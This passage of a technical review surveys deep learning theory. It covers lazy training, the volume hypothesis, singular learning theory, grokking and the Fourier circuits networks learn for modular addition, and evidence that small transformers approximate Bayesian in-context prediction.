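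In the lazy regime with squared loss, the trained network's output on a new input is its output before training plus a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples, as measured by the kernel. This comes close to a full account of the function, but lazy training builds no new mechanism in the hidden layers for researchers to find. The lazy regime also lacks much of what makes neural networks effective. On some tasks where only a few directions in the input matter, theorists have proved that feature-learning networks need fewer examples than kernel methods. Fine-tuning of language models may be closer to lazy training, according to recent work cited by Simon and colleagues, because it starts from features built by earlier training.

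### Is gradient descent responsible?

Although most of these results concern gradient descent, some researchers think good generalisation comes mainly from the architecture. According to the volume hypothesis, most of the weight settings that fit the training data also generalise, so almost any reasonable search would find a good one.

A procedure called guess and check tests this directly. The experimenter draws random weights until a set fits the training data, then measures how well that network does on new data. Chiang and colleagues found that these networks did about as well as those trained by gradient descent, and that greater width helped. Peleg and Hein then identified confounding factors in the experiment. In their own tests, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks, and extra width helped only gradient descent.

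In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a problem simple enough for them to prove what happens, in which a network reconstructs a matrix from fewer measurements than the matrix has entries. This is possible only if the matrix has some structure, which here is low rank (in a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row). The network produces its estimate by multiplying weight matrices, optionally with an activation function between them.

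They proved that guess and check gets worse as width grows, until it is no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. The theorem covers networks with no activation function, or with one that is symmetric about zero in the way tanh is. In a very wide random network, the entries of the matrix it produces become almost independent, so fitting the measured entries gives almost no information about the rest. In the earlier example of addition modulo 5, a network with independent random answers might get 20 pairs right, but its chance of also getting the other five right would still be 1 in 3,125. Gradient descent from small starting weights provably does well on a two-layer linear version of the matrix task, so in this case the optimiser is necessary for good generalisation.

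Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, because one direction dominates the others. If the target also has rank one, a random deep network that fits the measurements is probably close to the target, and the chance of failure shrinks in proportion to 1/depth. Experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements agreed with both results.

The theorem about width fixes the permitted training error in advance, and a stricter limit for each width might change the outcome. The theorem about depth requires linear networks, rescaled weights and a target of rank one, which is the structure that deep random products tend to have. This tendency would not help with a target that lacks that structure. So the architecture can supply all of the bias or almost none of it. Large networks are both wide and deep, and these theorems do not determine how much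 of the bias the architecture supplies in that case.

### The geometry of low-loss regions

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, is an attempt to explain the bias by the shape of the loss around a solution. Suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and its loss above the minimum is $u^2 + v^2$. The settings with a loss below $\varepsilon$ form a disc with area $\pi\varepsilon$. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$ instead, $u$ can rise while $v$ falls by the same amount without changing the loss. The low-loss settings form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. When $\varepsilon$ becomes 100 times smaller, the disc loses 99% of its area but the strip loses only 90%.

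In general the volume shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. $\lambda$ is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. If the data determine all $d$ weights, $\lambda = d/2$, and any freedom to change the weights without changing the loss makes $\lambda$ smaller. For example, a "dead" neuron outputs zero for every input, so its outgoing weights can take any value (Hoogland, 2025, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*).

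The coefficient matters because of how Bayesian learning works. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every setting of the weights and updates all of them as data arrive. After $n$ examples, the probability of a region of weights is approximately proportional to $e^{-F}$, with

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $L$ is the average loss at the best point in the region. Suppose one solution has an average loss 0.01 higher than another but a learning coefficient lower by 50. Up to about 54,500 examples the learner favours the simpler solution, and beyond that the more accurate one. Between solutions with equal loss, the one with the lower coefficient wins, which *Patterning* (2026) presents as a preference between algorithms.

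Unlike the compression bounds, the learning coefficient depends on the weights as well as the function. Two networks that compute the same function in different ways may differ in how freely their weights can vary without much increase in the loss.

The theory's weakness is that it describes Bayesian learning exactly but does not directly describe stochastic gradient descent, which is how engineers train networks (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). Hoogland acknowledges this gap and proposes testing the theory's predictions on real networks. The matrix results show that the gap can be large. Guess and check amounts to drawing a network from a Bayesian posterior, and in wide networks it provably selects worse solutions than gradient descent.

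Researchers estimate the coefficient by making many small random changes to the trained weights, favouring changes that keep the loss low, and averaging how much the loss rises. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked this estimate throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million weights. They split the run into five stages at the points where the estimate levelled off. In the first stage the model learned which token tends to follow which, and in the second it learned common longer sequences. In the third and fourth it formed an induction circuit, whose attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came next. Runs from other random starts had similar stages. The coefficient does not identify what forms in each stage, so the researchers had to find that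 out separately.

Some evidence also comes from larger models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) studied the open Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and found that models with higher estimated coefficients were harder to compress. For compression by rounding the weights, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true coefficient of a large transformer, so this is one of the few independent checks on the estimates.

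Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, ran a harder test. They used ablation and other interventions to identify 26 of the 144 attention heads and MLPs in Pythia-1B as a circuit for closing brackets, and only then measured the geometry. At the end of training, ranking all 144 components by the coefficient gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

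Ji and colleagues also tracked a simpler measure of curvature across 154 saved stages of training. Changes in a component's curvature correlated with changes in the effect of ablating it, with a median correlation of 0.51. But replacing each component's own ablation effect with the median for the whole model gave 0.50, so most of the agreement came from a trend that all the components shared. They also found that the usual sampling method moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. Earlier estimates for models of this size may therefore describe a much wider region than the theory does. So far, the measurements are better at showing when a network changes than at showing where in the network the change happens.

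### Learning mechanics

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues argued that results like these are the beginnings of a single theory, the learning mechanics mentioned earlier. They gave five lines of evidence:

1. Some settings have exact solutions, including deep linear networks and linearised ones.
2. Limits such as infinite width simplify the mathematics and bring out distinctions such as lazy and rich.
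3. Simple laws relate coarse quantities that anyone can measure during training.
4. Theorists can separate the effects of settings such as width and learning rate, so engineers can tune a small model and reuse its learning rate on a much wider one.
5. Different systems often behave alike. Two image generators with different architectures, for example, can turn the same random noise into almost the same picture.

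One of the laws concerns sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss. In a valley with curvature $c$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta c$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weights overshoot the bottom but end each step closer to it. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, and they end each step further away. The weights converge only if the curvature is below $2/\eta$, which is 20 here. When researchers train ordinary networks on the full data set at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there, because the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. A learning rate chosen for speed therefore also affects which solution training reaches. Theorists can explain why the sharpness stops rising, but they have no quantitative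 explanation of why it rises in realistic networks, or of how this affects the features a network learns.

The programme has no general account of what training minimises besides the loss. Many theorists believe that networks are biased towards simple functions, but Simon and colleagues say that this idea has a precise form only in very specific settings. Margin, rank and frequency are different measures of simplicity, and may order the same two functions differently. Program length, circuit size and the norm of the weights are candidates for a general measure, but there may be no such measure.

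Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Learning mechanics would explain how training forms the mechanisms that interpretability researchers find. It could also establish when interpretability's working assumptions hold, such as the assumption that features correspond to directions in activation space. Interpretability, in turn, gives theorists specific structures to explain.

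Critics object that the theory has had little practical effect beyond the scaling of learning rates and similar settings, for which toy models would have been enough. Simon and colleagues reply that theories of separate parts of the training process can be useful long before anyone has a theory of a whole language model, and they point to new optimisers and to methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. The reply is fair, but it supports something narrower than the "scientific theory of deep learning" in their title. Learning mechanics is not meant to recover the algorithm of any particular network.

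A deeper objection is that we lack a theory of data. Hoogland argues that data matter more than architecture, because training one architecture on two data sets gives very different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar representations. On this view, sophisticated theories of training have explained little about large language models because most of the relevant structure is in the text. Simon and colleagues answer that theories of training and of data are both necessary, and list a theory of natural data among their open problems.

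The experiments support that answer. Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment changed only the data, so a theory that ignores the data must fail. In the matrix task, gradient descent and guess and check used the same data and the same wide network, but only gradient descent generalised, so a theory based only on the data would fail too. The objection is more convincing as a point about research priorities, because theorists have much better models of gradient descent than of language.

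### Functions and algorithms

This work mainly answers the last of the four questions about a trained network, why training produced the function it did. It also identifies the function that training approaches for linear classifiers on separable data, and it accurately predicts the errors of linearised networks on new data. These explanations are more complete than those a generalisation bound provides.

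The explanations for linear and linearised networks are complete partly because the algorithms are simple. A linear network multiplies its input by matrices, and a linearised network's computation is equivalent to comparing the input with the training examples. In a large transformer, a preference for wide margins or low learning coefficients would narrow the possible solutions, but researchers would still have to work out which steps the remaining ones carry out. They need a description of an algorithm before they can explain why training produces it. Modular addition is one of the few tasks for which they have such a description and can compare it with margin theory's predictions.

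## What algorithm does a network learn for modular addition, and can theory predict it?

For addition modulo a prime number, researchers have nearly answered all four questions about the same network. They can test every possible input, so they know its errors and the function it computes. They have worked out most of its algorithm, and theorists have derived parts of that algorithm from how training works.

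### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) began this line of research in *Grokking* by training small transformers on part of the table for an operation such as addition or division modulo 97 and testing them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the networks had no information about size or order. In one run on division, with half of the table for training, the network fitted its training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and became almost perfect only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed jump "grokking".

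The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a task about rearrangements of five objects, when networks trained on 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other settings. For some operations, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the networks only memorised, even when trained on 95% of the table.

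We can infer little about a network's algorithm from grokking alone. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic. They attribute it to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression, which has no hidden layers. Amir's constructed system, described earlier, also jumps without any change in its features.

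### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) therefore examined the internals of a network that had grokked. It was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons, trained to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It generalised after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

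The algorithm they found works like a clock face. If the numbers from 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a total above 112 wraps around automatically. The network uses several such circles, each with its own frequency $k$. On each circle, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The computation has three steps:

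1. The embedding, which turns each input token into a vector, supplies the sine and cosine of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$ for a few frequencies.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$. For example, the cosine of the combined angle is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines.
3. For every candidate answer $c$, the output weights compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ and add up the results for all the frequencies. The candidate with the highest total is the network's answer.

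Take $a = 100$ and $b = 20$, whose sum is 120, or 7 modulo 113. On the circle with $k = 14$, the two inputs sit at 140.2° and 172.0°. The angles add up to 312.2°, which is where 7 sits. The table shows the scores of four candidates on the five frequencies that this network used, with equal weight for each frequency. (In the network itself the weights differ somewhat.)

| Candidate $c$ | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
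|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

At $c = 7$, the difference $a+b-c$ is 113, which is a whole number of turns on every circle, so all five terms equal 1 and the total is 5. For other values of $c$, the terms partly cancel. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from the closest wrong ones. With $k = 14$ alone, for example, 15 would score 0.998, because eight steps of 44.6° come to almost a full turn. With all five frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 23 and 104, which each total 2.59.

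### How good is the evidence?

Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves, to find the frequencies in the weights. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the embedding contained six in significant amounts, and later parts of the network mainly used the five in the table. The weights that convert the neurons' activity into answer scores depend almost entirely on ten directions in that activity, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted waves in $a+b$ explained 93–98% of the variance in activity along those directions. The five cosine terms explained 95% of the variance in the final scores.

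These matches could still have been incidental, so the researchers also ran ablations. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except these five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activity raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

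Together these results strongly support the algorithm. But ablating everything else improved the network's performance, so the network must also do something slightly harmful that the description leaves out. About 15% of the neurons also did not fit a single frequency well. The description predicts the network's answers very accurately, but its individual activations less accurately.

### What happens before the jump

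Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues follow it through training. They calculated one loss using only the five key frequencies, and another, on the training data, with those frequencies deleted. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples without using the key frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss barely changed, but deleting the key frequencies raised training loss by more and more, so the network was coming to rely on the circles. Test loss fell sharply only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution. Until then, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised solution had kept the general algorithm from performing well.

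The sudden jump was therefore the end of a gradual process. These measures cannot forecast the jump, though, because the key frequencies are known only after training. The role of weight decay is also uncertain. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without it or some other form of regularisation, but Power and colleagues' network grokked on division without weight decay. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account of a simpler network, which first memorises and then generalises in two stages, during which weight decay competes with the loss.

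### The clock and the pizza

Other networks seemed to add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed to weight both inputs equally. Both kinds often learned circles, but Zhong and colleagues argued that the two kinds used the circles differently, and called the algorithm above the clock and the new one the pizza.

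In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the points for $a$ and $b$, which gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The regions closest to each line look like slices of a pizza. The two algorithms give a candidate $c$ slightly different scores:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

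The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is close to zero when the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 3 and 9 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 12 and 10. A network that uses this method needs other circles to tell such pairs apart. The method's advantage is that it needs only absolute values, which two ordinary neurons can compute, whereas the clock method has to multiply.

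In a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. As Zhong and colleagues gradually restored ordinary attention, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. The researchers also found solutions they could not explain. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones met their strict criterion for circular embeddings. The others learned lines or more complicated curves.

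Two later papers argue that the clock and the pizza are not really competing algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe them as two ways of carrying out one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. A prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors that would give such remainders. But a neuron with a single frequency responds to numbers that lie close together on its circle, which gives an approximate clue to the answer. Several such clues together identify it.

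McCracken and colleagues also proved that if the frequencies are random, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, 4 frequencies modulo 113, or 12 modulo a million, are enough to give at least an even chance that the right answer scores higher than every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock does not occur naturally. In their study of 703 trained models, the inputs to the MLP's neurons formed the same flat disc of summed points with ordinary attention as with fixed attention. They found the disc even in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. If this is right, the multiplication that Nanda and colleagues assigned partly to attention happens mainly in the MLP.

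There is strong evidence that the networks share a first step. Whether they share the whole algorithm is less clear, because Zhong and colleagues measured that the correct answer's score depended heavily on $a-b$ in the fixed-attention network and much less in the other. Researchers have all the weights of these tiny networks and still disagree about how to describe them, partly because they use "algorithm" at different levels of detail.

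### Deriving the waves from the margin

A table would fit the examples as well as waves do, but *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) showed that, in a simplified network, waves follow from a preference for wide margins. The margin is the smallest gap, over all input pairs, between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score, compared across networks whose weights have the same overall size.

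Their network has one hidden layer, and its neurons square their input. For inputs $a$ and $b$, a neuron adds $(u_a + v_b)^2\, w_c$ to the score of candidate $c$, where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are lists of weights with one entry per number. When we expand the square, only the term $2u_av_bw_c$ depends on both inputs. The proof has four steps:

1. Replace the smallest gap by the average gap over all pairs and all wrong answers. This average is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons.
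2. Rewrite each contribution in terms of waves. It is proportional to $\sum_{j \neq 0} \hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j)$, where $\hat u(j)$ gives the strength and phase of frequency $j$ in $u$.
3. Find the neuron that makes this sum as large as possible for a fixed total of squared weights. Because each term is a product of three strengths, it pays to concentrate on one frequency. If a neuron divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of $\sqrt2$ and each product by a factor of about 2.83, so the two products together come to only 71% of the original.
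4. Combine neurons of this kind so that every pair has the same gap for every wrong answer. The smallest gap then equals the average, so no other network can have a wider margin.

Each neuron in a maximum-margin network uses exactly one frequency, with phases that fit together across $u$, $v$ and $w$. Some networks fit the whole table without such waves, but their margins are smaller.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The network needs at least $4(p-1)$ neurons for modulus $p$ (448 for $p = 113$), and the training data must include every pair. The size of the weights is measured by an unusual norm, which adds up the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. The theorem describes the best possible network under a vanishingly small penalty on the weights, but does not prove that gradient descent reaches it.

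In experiments that met these conditions, trained networks came close to the predicted margin, and almost every neuron had a single frequency. The single-frequency prediction also held approximately outside the theorem's assumptions. When Morwani and colleagues used ordinary neurons and an ordinary penalty for addition modulo 71, the main frequency typically carried about 90% of a neuron's wave strength.

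Margin theory correctly predicts the form of the neurons but not how many frequencies a transformer will use. A maximum-margin network for addition modulo 113 would use all 56 frequencies, whereas Nanda and colleagues' transformer mainly used five. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and fixed input vectors do learn all the frequencies, but that a trainable embedding or an extra layer reduces the number to a handful. They do not know why.

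### How a neuron settles on a frequency

He et al. study the training process, again in a two-layer network whose neurons square their input. At the start, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. These frequencies compete, and the one that comes to dominate starts out strong, with phases already well aligned between the two layers.

A simplified version shows why a small lead matters. Suppose a frequency has the same strength $r$ in each layer and its phases are aligned. Its strength in one layer then grows in proportion to the product of its strengths elsewhere in the neuron, so $r$ grows at the rate $r^2$. If one frequency starts at 0.011 and another at 0.010, the second is at about 0.1 when the first reaches 1, so a 10% lead has become a tenfold lead. Differences in strength between the components of a deep linear network grow for a similar reason.

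He and colleagues also explain how the neurons work together. A single neuron gives a noisy answer because squaring its input produces unwanted terms as well as the wave in $a+b$. Neurons with the same frequency end up with phases spread evenly around the circle, so most of the unwanted terms cancel when the network adds the neurons' outputs. In this design, the remaining terms create false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$, about half as high as the true one. For 100 + 20, the false peaks are at 87 and 40, but the true peak at 7 is higher, so the network still gives the right answer.

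The input encoding can also determine which frequencies a network learns first. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a network that adds modulo 20, with inputs encoded as three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learns the waves in separate steps. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends the analysis to longer sequences of inputs and finds that networks learn features in order of importance. When every number is a separate symbol, all frequencies are equally strong in the data, so the random starting weights determine which are learned first. Theory can then give the odds for each frequency, but predicting the actual outcome requires knowing the starting weights.

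### From addition to other operations

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, which is a set with an operation that combines any two elements, can be undone, and follows a few other rules. The rearrangements of five objects also form a group, but there the order of the two inputs matters. In a general group, irreducible representations take the place of frequencies. An irreducible representation assigns a matrix to each element so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices, and the matrices cannot be split together into smaller independent blocks.

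Morwani and colleagues' margin argument covers some of these groups, including the rearrangements of up to five objects. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite group and almost any random start, an idealised continuous form of gradient descent drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. The remaining matrices also reduce to rank one, the lowest rank a non-zero matrix can have. The proof assumes a two-layer network whose neurons square their input, training on the complete table, and outputs that are still small.

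This theorem predicts the weights of each neuron, but the full account of how the neurons jointly produce the answer covers only groups in which the order of combining elements does not matter. For other groups, experimenters have disagreed. *A Toy Model of Universality* concluded that networks multiply matrices. McCracken and colleagues recount that later researchers examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found that they instead track which subsets of the group the inputs belong to.

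### Why this case is unusually favourable

Nanda and colleagues knew what function their network computed, and Fourier transforms are a natural tool for studying that function. The network was also tiny, yet analysing it still took a great deal of manual work. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that other modular operations are harder to analyse because not all of them have a known analytical algorithm.

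The theorems depend on the task's exact symmetry. If we raise one input by 1 and lower the other by 1, the answer stays the same, and no pair of inputs is special. This symmetry let Morwani and colleagues replace the hardest case with an average over all cases. Natural language has no exact symmetry of this kind, so a similar proof would need a different starting point.

Training on the complete table simplifies the mathematics but leaves no new inputs to generalise to. The theorems therefore explain why a network would compute with waves, but not why a network trained on 30% of the table gets the other 70% right. The best available explanation is Nanda and colleagues' finding that the circles need smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay favours them. That explanation comes from experiments and has no comparable proof.

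He and colleagues present their work on groups as an example of learning mechanics. Simon and colleagues expect the learning mechanics of realistic networks to break down in many small, handcrafted cases, and modular addition is one of those. The methods succeeded here, but either result would have been weak evidence about whether they will work on a language model.

Some evidence suggests that the circuit itself occurs more widely. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports the same kind of MLP circuit in a model trained on a larger arithmetic task, where one neuron's input matched the predicted wave of frequency 11 almost perfectly. Researchers have also found Fourier features in large language models that do arithmetic. In these cases researchers knew what to look for, but they have no formula to start from for most of what a language model does.

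## Do transformers perform Bayesian inference on their context?

Researchers studying modular addition had a formula to look for inside the network. Probability theory provides one for in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights. If the tasks come from a known family, Bayes' rule gives the best possible predictions, and small transformers can come very close to them. It is less clear what this shows about the computation inside the transformers.

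### The ideal predictor

Suppose each training sequence records the tosses of a new coin, which lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and both kinds of coin are equally common. After one head, the probability that the coin is of the 80% kind is 0.8. The chance that the next toss is also a head is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This is the posterior predictive, which averages the predictions of all the hypotheses and weights each by its probability given the data. (Solomonoff induction does the same with all computer programs as the hypotheses.)

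In general, let $\theta$ be the unknown task (here, the kind of coin), $c$ the examples in the context, $x$ a new input and $y$ its answer. A network gives the answer a probability $q(y \mid x, c)$, and training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log q(y \mid x, c)$. Over unlimited data from the whole family of tasks, the predictor with the lowest possible loss is the posterior predictive. If $p$ is the true distribution of $y$ given $x$ and $c$, the proof takes two lines:

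$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

$$p = \sum_{\theta} \Pr(\theta \mid c)\;\Pr(y \mid \theta, x).$$

In the first line, the entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on the network, and the divergence is zero only when $q = p$. The second line writes $p$ as an average over tasks, assuming that the new input alone gives no clue to the task. (For a continuous range of tasks, the sum becomes an integral.)

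The theorem specifies only the ideal function. It holds for a transformer, a recurrent network and a giant lookup table, so it cannot show which steps a network takes or whether a real network reaches that ideal.

A network's excess loss equals its average divergence from the ideal predictor, so it measures how close the network comes to the ideal. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one small transformer on the two kinds of coin and another on coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. After ten heads in a row, the ideal probability of another head is 80% for the first training set and 92% for the second. On sequences from the two kinds of coin, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The two ideal predictors differed by 2.290 bits, so each network had learned the prior it was trained on.

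Other families were harder. In one, each of 16 symbols encoded a pair of hidden values, and the code changed from sequence to sequence. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer transformers still did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training came within about 0.002 bits per token of the ideal.

### Early accounts of in-context learning

In 2022 Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. In their model, every training document has a hidden concept, and a predictor uses the examples in a prompt to infer which concept applies. They proved that this works for a simplified kind of text as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes a predictor that has already learned the training distribution, so it doesn't show how a transformer performs the inference.

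The same year, von Oswald and colleagues proposed a mechanism, in which attention carries out gradient descent during the forward pass. Suppose the prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and the task is to fit a linear model $w \cdot x$. Starting from $w = 0$, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate $\eta$, leads to the prediction

$$w \cdot x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

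An attention head can compute this sum if it scores each example by $x_i \cdot x$ and takes $y_i$ as the information to pass on. (This requires linear attention, which omits the usual step of turning the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.)

Gradient descent and Bayesian inference are compatible explanations here, because Bayes' rule specifies the function and gradient descent is an algorithm that computes it. For example, if $w$ is a single number with a Gaussian prior of variance 1, and the average of $y_i x_i$ over many examples equals $w$ plus noise of variance 0.25, then the Bayesian estimate is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 times that average. One gradient step with $\eta$ = 0.8 gives the same estimate.

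Induction heads, the copying heads described above as a stage in training, depend on a head in an earlier layer that records at each position which token came just before it. The induction head can then find the position that follows an earlier copy of the current token. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the current token is "Ada", this circuit raises the probability of "Lovelace". In 2022 Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form at the point in training when in-context learning abruptly improves.

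A related circuit can do Bayesian prediction for Markov chains in which each token depends only on the one before. For a chain with a uniform prior, the ideal predictor counts what has followed the current token and adds one to every count. If A and B are the only tokens, and A has been followed by B twice and by A once, the probability that B follows the next A is 3/5. Attention can gather the earlier cases, and an MLP can turn the counts into probabilities.

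The benefit of training on ordered sequences depends on the family of sequences. Feder and Urbanke compared a transformer trained on ordered sequences with one trained on shuffled sequences. The second could learn how common each token was but not what tends to follow it. Where order mattered, the first did better by 0.263 bits per token after 64 tokens, close to the 0.262-bit gap between the corresponding Bayesian predictors. Where order carried no information, the first did slightly worse, as the theory predicts.

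The number of different tasks in training also affects how transformers make predictions. In 2023 Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression with varying numbers of tasks. With few tasks, the networks behaved like a Bayesian predictor whose prior contained only those tasks. Above a certain number, they behaved like ridge regression, which is the Bayesian answer for a Gaussian prior over all possible tasks, and they could solve tasks they had not been trained on.

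If the training set contains only lines with slopes 1 and 3, and a prompt gives many points near a line of slope 2.2, the predictor with the narrow prior predicts a slope of 3, while ridge regression estimates about 2.2. By the theorem, the predictor with the narrow prior minimises the loss on the training tasks. The networks therefore generalised to new tasks because they had not reached that minimum, and some implicit bias must have favoured the broader solution.

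### Tasks with an exact answer

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, measured how closely transformers match the exact posterior on tasks where it has a formula, which they call "Bayesian wind tunnels". In the first task, every sequence has its own random bijection, a one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The network sees the pairs one at a time and predicts the output for each new input. There are $20! \approx 2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible bijections, too many for the network to memorise.

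At position $k$, the network has seen $k-1$ outputs, and all the others are equally likely. The uncertainty, or entropy, is therefore

$$H(k) = \log_2(20 - k + 1) \text{ bits}.$$

At $k = 5$ there are 16 possible outputs left, so the entropy is 4 bits. Agarwal and colleagues write that the entropy falls by one bit with every pair, but this contradicts their formula. The first pair lowers it only from 4.32 to 4.25 bits, and it falls by a full bit only when the number of possible outputs drops from two to one.

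A transformer with 2.67 million weights matched the correct entropy with an average error of 0.003 bits. Matching the entropy doesn't guarantee the right predictions, because a network could also get 4 bits by spreading its probability evenly over 16 wrong symbols, so the researchers compared the full distributions too. For new inputs, the divergence was $8.2 \times 10^{-4}$ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the network misplaced about 2.7% of its probability. This is very close to the posterior, but Agarwal and colleagues overstate the match when they call it "exact".

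The second task uses hidden Markov models. Such a system moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol that depends on its current state. To track the state, an ideal observer first allows for a possible move and then applies Bayes' rule to the new symbol:

$$m_j = \sum_i b_i\,M_{ij}, \qquad b_j^{\text{new}} = \frac{e_j\,m_j}{\sum_k e_k\,m_k},$$

where $b_i$ is the observer's current probability for state $i$, $M_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $e_j$ is the probability that state $j$ emits the symbol just seen. Suppose there are two states, the system stays where it is 90% of the time, and the first state emits red 80% of the time and the second 20%. Starting from even odds, one red symbol makes the first state 80% likely. Allowing for a move reduces this to 74%, and a second red symbol raises it to about 92%.

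For every sequence, Agarwal and colleagues drew a new model with five states and five symbols and supplied its probabilities at the start. Over 20 observations, the length used in training, a transformer's predictions diverged from the ideal by $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ nats. Its average error in entropy was 0.000075 bits at 20 observations, 0.0125 at 30 and 0.029 at 50. The error did not jump at the training length, which the researchers regard as strong evidence for a general recursive algorithm. But it grew almost 400-fold between 20 and 50 observations, so the network had learned at best an approximation that gradually becomes less accurate on longer sequences. A network trained without attention in its top two layers lost accuracy much sooner, and its error reached 1.79 bits at 50 observations.

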